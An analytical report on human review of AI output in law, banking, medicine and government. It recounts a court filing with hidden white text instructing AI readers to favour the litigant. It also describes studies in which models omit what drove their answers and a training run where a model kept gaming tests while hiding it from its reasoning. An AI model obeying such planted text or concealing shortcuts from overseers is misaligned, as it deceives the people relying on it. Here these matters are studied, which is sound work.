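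The listed errors take very different kinds of work to catch. A lawyer can easily look up a false citation, but to notice that a brief omits the deciding precedent, the lawyer must already know of it or go looking for it.

### From draft to signature

The reviewer chooses which claims in the output to test, compares each with a source, corrects any errors and signs the result. The check can fail at any of these steps, even after the reviewer has found an error.

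In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins illustrates this with three recent court cases. Hopkins, who has worked in British policing, investigations and risk, objects to the phrase "human review" because it covers several safeguards that fail in different ways.

In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a litigant without a lawyer hid tiny white text in court filings. Most of it instructed any AI system reading the document to agree with the litigant's position. The attempt failed because the Connecticut court was not using AI to decide the matter. But a clerk checking an AI summary of that filing against the visible page would not have seen the instruction that shaped the summary.

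*Arbuckle v Tanner* involved AI-generated court transcripts that carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had not produced or certified them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, compared the two and found 39 discrepancies, then contacted the transcriber. Hopkins points out that nobody found the problem by examining the same document more closely. The lawyers needed persistence and a second source, but did not have to be better at transcription than the software.

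In *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found the invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The court received the uncorrected draft. If his account is right, he was able and diligent enough to find the errors, and more training in checking AI output would have made no difference. Hopkins proposes tying each approval to a specific version, so that nobody can replace the document unnoticed after the reviewer has signed it.

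Most of the variation in how much expertise a check needs comes from the comparison with a source. For a legal brief, it might look like this:

| Question about the brief | How to answer it | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited case exist? | Search a legal database | Access and a few minutes |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | Search the judgment | Access and a few minutes |
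| Does the case support the point? | Read the judgment | Legal training |
| Is the argument sound? | Work through the reasoning | About the skill needed to write it |
| What does the brief omit? | Research the question afresh | The skill needed to write it, and much of the time |

Auditors trace ledger entries back to invoices to test whether the entries are genuine, and trace invoices to the ledger to test whether any entries are missing. Under a rule to verify AI output, staff do only the first kind of check, from the output to the source. However carefully they do it, they will not discover what the draft left out.

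### Fabricated citations and what they show

The best-known failures belong in the top two rows of the table. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a lawyer filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT itself whether they were real, and it answered that they were. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

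Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that involve material invented by AI. By November 2025 it held more than 500. The total doesn't measure how often lawyers who use AI submit invented material, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound, and the database omits fabrications that no court noticed or discussed.

Large firms with plenty of staff have failed in the same way. Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms in the United States, filed briefs with AI-generated citations to cases that do not exist. The episode is good evidence that employing able people does not ensure that one of them checks the output. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, posted by early May 2026, goes further and treats the episode as conclusive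 proof that human review cannot work, on the grounds that if lawyers of this calibre cannot catch the errors, nobody can. But the post offers no evidence that anyone at the firm looked up the cases and was still deceived, and a junior lawyer or a librarian could easily find out whether a judgment exists.

Consultants have had similar trouble. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to Australia's employment department on the system that penalises job seekers. The report cited nonexistent academic works and included an invented quotation from a judgment about Robodebt, the welfare scheme whose staff had passed on debt notices without proper review. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors, partly because the report credited a colleague with a book outside their field. The corrected version disclosed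 the use of an OpenAI model.

Rudge knew the field well enough to suspect one reference at a glance. Deloitte did not need that knowledge, because searching a catalogue for every reference would have exposed the same book, so this too was a lack of diligence. The department kept the report's recommendations, but removing the false references did not show whether the analysis behind those recommendations was sound.

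So in most of these cases, reviewers could have caught the error but didn't check. But it is hard to generalize from them. An invented case becomes a scandal because an opponent or a judge can prove in minutes that it doesn't exist. If a brief cites only real cases but misses a better argument, the client may lose without anyone learning why. The public record therefore overrepresents errors that diligence would have caught, and provides little evidence of how often reviewers approve bad analysis.

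Even simple checks take time, which gives staff a reason to skip them. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting, but then an experienced colleague spends fifteen minutes checking sources, correcting mistakes and making sure the right version goes out. This may still be sensible, but the organisation should know who is doing the extra work. If it increases the volume of work to be checked or loses experienced staff, the safeguard weakens even though the risk register still lists "human review".

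This problem is fairly easy to fix for citations. An employer can require staff to file a copy of every cited judgment, with the relevant passage marked, before the document is released. The reviewer then has to open each source, and a supervisor who knows no law can easily see if one is missing.

### Whether full checking cancels the time saved

Careful checking helps less when the output is an analysis, because the reviewer has to already know the right analysis or work it out. Relins and Birks therefore conclude that police policies promise both the time saved by automating analytical work and the safety of human judgement over that work, but can't deliver both. A more thorough review reduces the time saved. In July 2026 they called this kind of human-in-the-loop oversight "incoherent", and they recommend pausing operational police use of general-purpose models until better evidence exists.

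Their argument depends on the fact that open-ended writing can mislead even when every sentence is true. Correct facts can support a faulty inference, and a summary can overemphasise one piece of evidence while omitting another. A reviewer who checks the sentences one at a time will then approve a misleading document.

The reviewer also cannot safely judge an analysis by how well it reads. When a colleague writes a report, muddled reasoning is some warning of a bad conclusion. Relins and Birks argue that a language model's fluency is not a guide to whether its conclusion is right, and that the reasons it gives often differ from what produced the conclusion. They cite a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, covering 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. That finding applies best to models adjusted or instructed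 to persuade. A tool that summarises case files may not have the same fault, but its prose will still be smooth whether or not it is right.

How long a full check takes depends on which part of the work the tool replaced. Suppose an analyst needs six hours to read a case file and two more to write an assessment. A model drafts the assessment in a minute, with 30 factual claims and a page reference for each. If each reference takes four minutes to look up, the analyst can check them all in two hours and still save six. This check will find claims that the file does not support, but it won't find a witness statement that contradicts the draft if the draft never mentions it. To find that, the analyst must read the file. Reading it and then comparing it with the draft for half an hour takes six and a half hours, so the tool saves only an hour and a half.

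Relins and Birks are nearly right in this example. Fully checking the AI's output takes up most of the time it saved the analyst, leaving only the time the analyst would have spent writing it up.

Even a reviewer who already knows the right analysis may still gain from the tool, because writing it up is a separate task. An officer who has interviewed a witness can spot a serious omission in a draft summary without repeating the interview. Police officers spend a substantial part of their time on paperwork, as Relins and Birks themselves say, so a tool that only did the writing could be useful. The argument is strongest when a police force gives a model a file that nobody on the staff has read, which is also where the largest savings are.

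Staff can check some outputs with a quick test that needs no special skill, such as whether the figures in a financial summary add up to a known total. Such a test can still miss serious flaws. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein of AI-written programs, chosen because automated tests could check them. Programs that passed the tests were often still unfit for use.

### Partial checks and spot checks

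A reviewer could instead test only some of the claims, such as ten citations picked at random from a brief with 40. If ten of the 40 are invented, the chance of finding at least one is about 96 per cent, and a sensible reviewer would then reject the draft or check the rest. If only two are invented, the chance falls to about 44 per cent. Spot checks within a document are much better at exposing sloppy work than at finding a rare error in work that is mostly right. Looking up all 40 citations might take little more than an hour, so a lawyer has no good reason to check only a sample.

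Checking the claims on which the decision depends, such as the claimant's income and the date they stopped work in a benefits case, is better than checking claims at random. This protects against false statements that matter, but the reviewer has to know which facts matter, and the draft influences that judgement. If the reviewer chooses only from the claims in the draft, any fact the model left out will go unchecked.

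Sampling across documents answers Relins and Birks better. If an organisation has 1,000 AI-written summaries, its staff can pick 50 at random and compare them with the full underlying files. They repeat the whole analysis for only one file in 20, so they keep most of the time saved. Similarly, under the American Bar Association's opinion, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if they have already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate.

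The lawyer should know that even if all 50 summaries turn out to be sound, the organisation can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 60 of the 1,000 are defective. That may be good enough for a company sorting old contracts, but it does not protect a person whose own file is summarised wrongly.

Relins and Birks also object to applying the result to new work. A narrow tool does one fixed task, so a test in one setting is informative about another. Open-ended writing often has no agreed standard of success, and a summary that is adequate for allocating staff may be dangerous for a decision about a child's safety. Changing the model can also change its faults in ways the old sample would not reveal. These are good reasons to repeat the test for each use and each version, but they don't show that sampling is useless. A police force that sampled its own summaries would produce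 some of the evidence that Relins and Birks want.

Sampling also requires reviewers who can do the analysis well unaided, though it requires them less often than checking every output would. If the staff who re-read the 50 files would miss the crucial witness statement themselves, they will score a summary that omits it as a good one.

### "Effective challenge" in US banking

Bank supervisors have long asked banks to have experts examine the model rather than every output. In 2011 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve made "effective challenge" a guiding principle for managing the statistical models banks use for lending and risk. They defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who could identify a model's limitations and bring about changes, and said it depended on those people's incentives, competence and influence.

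That 2011 guidance is no longer in force. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of 17 April, rescinded it, and a Federal Reserve cover letter confirms that new guidance supersedes it. The two agencies issued the new guidance with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the principle and rewords it. "Objective experts" now carry out the critical analysis, from a model's development through to its monitoring in use. They need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing in the organisation to "effect any change". The guidance requires expertise more explicitly than most review clauses do, and its requirement for standing addresses the common problem that a junior reviewer may be right but ignored.

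Effective challenge also depends less than case-by-case review on out-reasoning the model. One method in the guidance, outcomes analysis, compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If a model predicted that 2 per cent of a group of borrowers would default and 4 per cent did, the challenger can see that something is wrong without being able to predict defaults better than the model. Experts can also benchmark one model against another. According to the guidance, such methods may be more practical for some models than evaluating the theory behind those models.

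Outcomes analysis works only when the bank can observe the outcome. A bank may wait years to see whether a mortgage defaults, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. There may be no later event to compare with a written summary of a customer's file, so the challenger has to judge the summary's quality directly.

The April guidance does not cover that situation, because it excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that act on their own) as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies leave each bank to find suitable controls through its own risk management, and said in April that they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. The guidance is also unenforceable, so a bank faces no supervisory criticism for ignoring it. The agencies can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poorly managed models.

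The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap, since it applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. It lists "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" among its components. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that banks may adjust human involvement to a system's autonomy, its volume of work, and how serious and reversible its consequences are. It defines a human on the loop as someone with the "authority and practical ability to intervene", so a job title alone would not be enough. But the framework is for examiners and, as Morrison Foerster note, creates no enforceable requirements for banks. A bank that uses a language model to write credit assessments can therefore decide for itself whether anyone must challenge the model and how expert that person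 has to be.

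## Clinical rules that rely on the clinician's independent judgement

Bank examiners expect someone to challenge a model, but the bank still answers to its regulator. In US medicine, the expectation that a clinician will review software's advice can exempt the software from regulation as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain "clinical decision support" software, which advises on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, from the legal definition of a medical device.

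The software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's laboratory results or a clinical guideline. Its recommendations must support a health care professional, not a patient. Its maker must intend it to let that professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't "rely primarily" on it when they diagnose or treat someone.

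The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January. Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but it counts as a device, and the agency can require its maker to obtain clearance or approval first. Software that meets all four can reach a hospital without that scrutiny. The clinician's review therefore replaces an outside check, whereas most review clauses only add a check.

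The fourth criterion is also about intention. A developer meets it by giving clinicians enough information to review a recommendation. Nobody has to show that clinicians read the information, or that those who read it reject incorrect recommendations.

### What the developer must disclose

The FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. They should list the medical information it needs and explain how to obtain it. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether those results apply to their own patients. For each patient, the output should point out missing or unexpected data. The agency recommends this however complex the software is, and even if it is proprietary.

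In one example that passes, the software lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It identifies the practice guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria and flags any gaps in the record. A kidney specialist can open the guidelines and check the match.

In one example, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram fails the requirement that clinicians be able to review its recommendations independently. The developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reports its overall performance. But the clinician can't see which information the software took from the record or which variables drove the recommendation, and has too little detail to judge whether the test data were independent of the training data. The FDA would therefore regulate the software as a device. This decision doesn't depend on accuracy,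 so a very good tool could fail for lack of disclosure while a mediocre one passed.

In both examples, the FDA says the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines or assess the studies. That comes close to writing into the guidance the assumption that clinicians can review the recommendations. The agency does not ask developers to test this assumption, although it notes that some may need usability testing to find out if they meet the criterion. A usability test might show that oncologists can find and understand the supporting studies, but to learn whether they can review the recommendations, the developer would have to include some wrong recommendations and count how many the oncologists rejected.

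The expectation about time is also optimistic. In another example that passes, the software ranks chemotherapy drugs using outcomes from a database of clinical studies and gives the oncologist the full reports. If a ranking rests on ten studies and each takes 20 minutes to read properly, reading them all takes more than three hours. The FDA sensibly tells developers to avoid overloading the user and to summarise the strength of each study, but an oncologist who reads only the summaries is relying on the developer's account of the evidence.

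### Urgent decisions and automation bias

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. A program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid device regulation in practice, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The agency makes a similar distinction between chronic back pain and acute back pain after an injury.

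The law firm Covington points out that the FDA has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical. A routine ten-minute appointment leaves little time to read a clinical study, even though it is not an emergency.

The FDA gives automation bias as a reason for treating urgent software differently, arguing that people who must act quickly can't consider other information and so rely more on the software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm's analysis, objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and that the agency cites only a 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. The complaint about the source is fair, but newer clinical experiments support the FDA's concern. They found the bias in laboratory readings where no patient was waiting, so urgency is probably too narrow a test for it.

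Little of this approach is new. The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. The 2022 version excluded time-critical software under the third criterion, which covers what counts as a recommendation. The new version relies on the fourth instead, so the reasoning depends more openly on whether the clinician can review the advice, though the outcome for developers is much the same.

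A more important change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. In 2022 the FDA expected a list of options. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single option, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington notes that the agency does not define how a developer should determine that only one option is appropriate. Without a list, the clinician has to think of any alternatives unaided.

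### A basis the clinician can read but not judge

Disclosure lets the clinician see the basis of a recommendation, and in some cases that is enough. The kidney specialist can compare the patient with the guideline. A doctor may also notice that the developer tested a tool only on adults under 65, or that the record omits a recent blood test. A doctor could catch these problems even if the software were better at choosing treatments, so this part of the criterion does not rely on the doctor having better judgement than the software.

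Checking a recommendation is harder when the software weighs many variables together. A clinician may read that a tool was right for 92 per cent of patients in a well-run study, and accept that those patients resembled their own, but still not know which of the next hundred recommendations will be wrong. To find the errors, they would need to spot faults in how the software weighed particular cases, and a description of how the developer built the algorithm doesn't teach them to do that.

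In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians spot a faulty AI model. Clinicians judged the likely causes of acute respiratory failure in nine written cases, two of them without AI to establish a baseline (HealthDay, 2023). Advice from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points when it came with an explanation. Advice from a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with an explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant.

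The explanations in that study highlighted the areas of a chest X-ray that the model relied on, which is much less than the FDA asks developers to disclose. Fuller information might have helped more, but most of the harm from the model's bad advice remained even with these explanations.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

In simple software, the stated basis for a recommendation is the actual basis. For example, a program may compare a potassium level with a guideline threshold and trigger an alert when the level crosses it. A language model, however, generates both its answer and its explanation as text, and the explanation can omit whatever most influenced the answer.

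In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models the same questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent, though both models are now old.

A more recent result from Google shows how training can make written reasons less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduce the company's safety work on Gemini 4 Argon in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of doing the task, to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the beginning of the run to 36.4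 per cent by the end. These figures are in Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

The model kept taking shortcuts. Its reasoning used terms associated with them 61 per cent less often, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

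This was one small run, separate from any production model, so the percentages can't be applied to clinical software. But it does show that a model's reasoning can come to look cleaner while its behaviour gets worse. A clinician who sees only the reasoning can't tell that this has happened, and an ordinary description of the model's development and validation wouldn't reveal it.

Some models may also put less of their reasoning into words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the sequential reasoning typical of such models.

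A model's stated reason can be sound even if it didn't produce the answer. Suppose a model recommends a blood thinner and cites a guideline. A pharmacist can confirm that the guideline recommends that drug for this patient, so it matters little what led the model to suggest it. Unreliable reasons are most harmful when no single source settles the question, for example when a model weighs a frail patient's chance of surviving surgery against the quality of life they could expect without it. The doctor can then check the model's explanation only against their own analysis of the case.

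The FDA's guidance lists "AI/ML techniques" among the approaches that a developer might summarise for users, but as Covington observes, it does not explain how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria. The agency also has not said whether a fluent rationale supplied with every answer would count as a basis for independent review if it did not reflect how the model reached that answer.

### Rules that reserve a decision for physicians

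State insurance laws rely on clinicians' judgement to protect patients from wrongful refusals. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI tool used by a health insurer "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved", must decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

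This clause would keep much of its value even if the physician were less accurate than the software. Like Anthropic's rule for insurance claims, it applies to unfavourable decisions, so a physician who mistakenly overrules the software does not deprive the patient of care. The physician also has a licence at stake, and because the law specifies what they must consider, an inspector can check whether they opened the patient's record without having to judge whether the decision was right.

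A physician who signs without looking at the case does not protect the patient. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software had flagged a mismatch between the diagnosis and the treatment. Cigna disputed the account and described the software as a simple tool for speeding up payments. A licensed doctor was formally responsible for every refusal, so a rule that only reserves the decision for physicians would have changed little. Enforcing a duty to consider each patient's history would have made a substantial difference.

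Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials personally and to exercise independent medical judgement. The director may not rely solely on recommendations from another source, but could comply with this restriction by adding very little to the software's recommendation. The same is true of the bans on "solely" automated decisions in Green's survey.

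The medical profession's own rules mostly concern qualifications and responsibility. The American Medical Association's policy calls for a "qualified human" at specified points in decisions that AI influences, and defines this person as a licensed physician trained to provide the same service without AI. This demanding standard ensures that the reviewer could redo the work, but not that a physician who has just read the AI's answer will notice when it is wrong. The Federation of State Medical Boards, in guidance from 2024, holds physicians responsible for how they use AI, which gives them a reason to be careful.

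In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI advised hospitals to monitor the quality of their AI tools, train staff and report safety problems. These measures give a hospital some protection that doesn't depend on the individual clinician catching each error.

### Experiments with radiologists

Software that analyses images fails the first criterion, so the FDA regulates it as a device whatever it discloses. Radiology is still the best field for studying independent review, because researchers can give the same images to many experts and compare their answers.

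Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw each image alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays. Most of the conditions in the study have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined assessments of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answers.

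The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participating radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their estimates towards the AI's but did not raise their accuracy on average. They became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which by itself would only have limited the benefit. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each put the chance of pneumonia at 70 per cent, starting from even odds. If they had separate evidence, the combined chance would be about 84 per cent. If both estimates are based on the same shadow, it is still 70 per cent. A radiologist who makes this mistake can do worse with the AI's prediction than without it.

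Clinical history, by contrast, did improve the radiologists' accuracy. It included the referring doctor's reasons for the scan and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. This supports keeping a person involved for the information they have, at least until the software can read the same record, more than it supports having them check the AI's answer. The researchers calculated that most cases were best given either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone.

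In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring stressed that these findings concern classifiers rather than generative AI. He suggested training people to combine the two sources of evidence better, or building AI that focuses on information the human has not already used. Another possibility is to show only some predictions. In a simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found that withholding poor predictions helped when the human outperformed the AI, but that showing all predictions worked better when the AI outperformed the human.

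Other experiments have found too much deference instead of too little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The readers' ratings after wrong and correct suggestions give their catch and false-correction rates, and from those the break-even accuracy:

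| Readers' experience | Catch rate | False-correction rate | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 49% |
| Moderate | 24.8% | 18.7% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 72% |

The later suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time. Experience helped a great deal, but at these rates even the most experienced readers would raise accuracy only to about 71 per cent, and the least experienced would lower it to 62. The study was small, and its simulated AI made far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, though rarer errors tend to be harder to catch.

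The share of errors due to deference can also look alarming when the total is small. In a randomised crossover study, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians read MRI scans of 200 knee ligaments for tears, with and without AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites the study's finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors clinicians made with AI. If they misread four scans in a hundred with AI, automation bias would account for about two of them. The AI also corrected some of the clinicians' mistakes and improved their accuracy overall, so it could make patients safer even if deference caused nearly half of the remaining errors.

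### Asking for the clinician's answer first

A hospital could protect independence by making clinicians record a diagnosis before they see the AI's, though the fourth criterion does not require this. In all seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues examined, clinicians answered before seeing the AI's answer, but the losses still occurred in four. The endoscopists who improved on the AI had also answered first, but they started out better than the AI, and a newer model could remove that advantage. Recording an answer first shows what the clinician thought, but the clinician still has to decide which answer to trust when the two disagree.

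Radiologists' behaviour can also change a lot while the rule they work under stays the same. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year.

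The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard. The second explanation is plausible because the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the period. Patient mortality did not change, but it is an insensitive measure because few deaths depend on one disputed scan. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, they can't all have been exercising good judgement about the same software.

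### Trials with language models

Language models are closer to what the fourth criterion covers, because they can advise on a written case without analysing an image. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to use their usual reference sources with or without GPT-4. The median diagnostic score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians gained almost nothing from access to a system that outscored them.

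A second trial by Goh's group, published in 2025, had a better result. It asked 92 physicians how they would manage a patient's care, where several answers may be defensible. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. But they scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so the trial gave no sign that the physicians improved on the model.

Neither trial was designed to measure the effect of wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They randomised 44 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan to see either sound advice on six cases or advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The physicians who saw the errors scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others, despite their training and their freedom to consult other sources and ignore the model.

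*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of a nudge to counter this bias, with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases. The aim is "trust calibration", in which physicians scrutinise a recommendation more closely when it is less likely to be accurate. A nudge can remind physicians to look again, but if they still can't recognise the error, it has to give some indication of which recommendations are doubtful. The independent judgement then comes partly from the nudge.

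In the most encouraging large study, a language model checked clinicians' work, reversing the usual roles. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Korom and colleagues from OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians made their own decisions while the model checked the record in the background and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

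The study did not measure the model alone, so it can't show whether the clinicians improved on it. But the arrangement required less of them than the fourth criterion does. A clinician who received a warning already knew the patient, had formed a view and needed only to reconsider one point. If the model missed a mistake, the patient was no worse off than without it, unless the clinician had become less careful because they expected a warning.

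## Government rules that a person must make or be able to overturn the decision

Under the clinical rules, a professional reviews advice. Government rules more often focus on the person affected, who is guaranteed a decision that a human has made or can overturn. Some require only that a human take part, while others require the human to be competent, to have authority over the decision, or to have a real effect on it. An official who has full authority but can't see that an output is wrong would satisfy some of these rules and not others.

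### Decisions made "solely" by a machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

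Read literally, the restriction in Article 22 of the GDPR requires only that somebody take part in the decision. Europe's data protection authorities interpret it more strictly in their guidelines, which exclude token gestures and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore still applies when a bank employee signs every refusal, if the score effectively settles the outcome. The test depends on the human's actual effect on the outcome, but the court did not specify how much effect is enough.

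In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on what counts in particular kinds of case. Organisations have more freedom than before to automate significant decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records, provided they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

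California has a more precise definition, in rules that apply from January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a commentary for an association of privacy professionals, lists its three parts. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, consider it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to decide differently. If a business's reviewers meet this test, the business is exempt from the rules on automated decisions. Human review then replaces other protections, as it does under the FDA's criteria for clinical software. But a reviewer can know what a credit score of 640 means without being able to tell that a particular applicant's 640 is wrong.

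If the official is less accurate than the system, human involvement gives the applicant little protection against a wrong refusal, even if a regulator judges that involvement to be meaningful. The right to give a point of view protects the applicant better. An applicant can explain that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name, and an official needs no special skill to see that the score was based on the wrong record.

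### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand its limitations, detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

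Part of this would protect people even if the overseer were less accurate than the system. If a benefits tool suddenly gives every applicant the same score, a junior clerk can see that the tool has broken and stop it. But a single wrong score among thousands of right ones looks normal, so to catch it the overseer has to judge that case better than the system did. Neither article requires anyone to measure whether overseers can do this.

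Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces in CCTV footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities if this would be disproportionate. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 40 per cent of false matches and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of true ones. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 16 per cent of false matches, but at least one will reject 19 per cent of true ones. That may be worth it when a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest, even if the software matches faces better than either reviewer. The second reviewer helps less if a lookalike who fools one reviewer usually fools the other.

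The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Even on the original timetable, regulators would have had only a few months to show what they accept as effective oversight.

### Rules for agencies in Canada and the United States

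Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making ranks federal decisions from one to four by impact, partly according to how hard their effects are to reverse. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels a person must make the final decision and staff need training on the system. If the system is more accurate than its reviewers, this rule makes more sense as a way to ensure that someone is accountable for the most serious decisions than as a way to improve accuracy, since it leaves those decisions to the less accurate judge.

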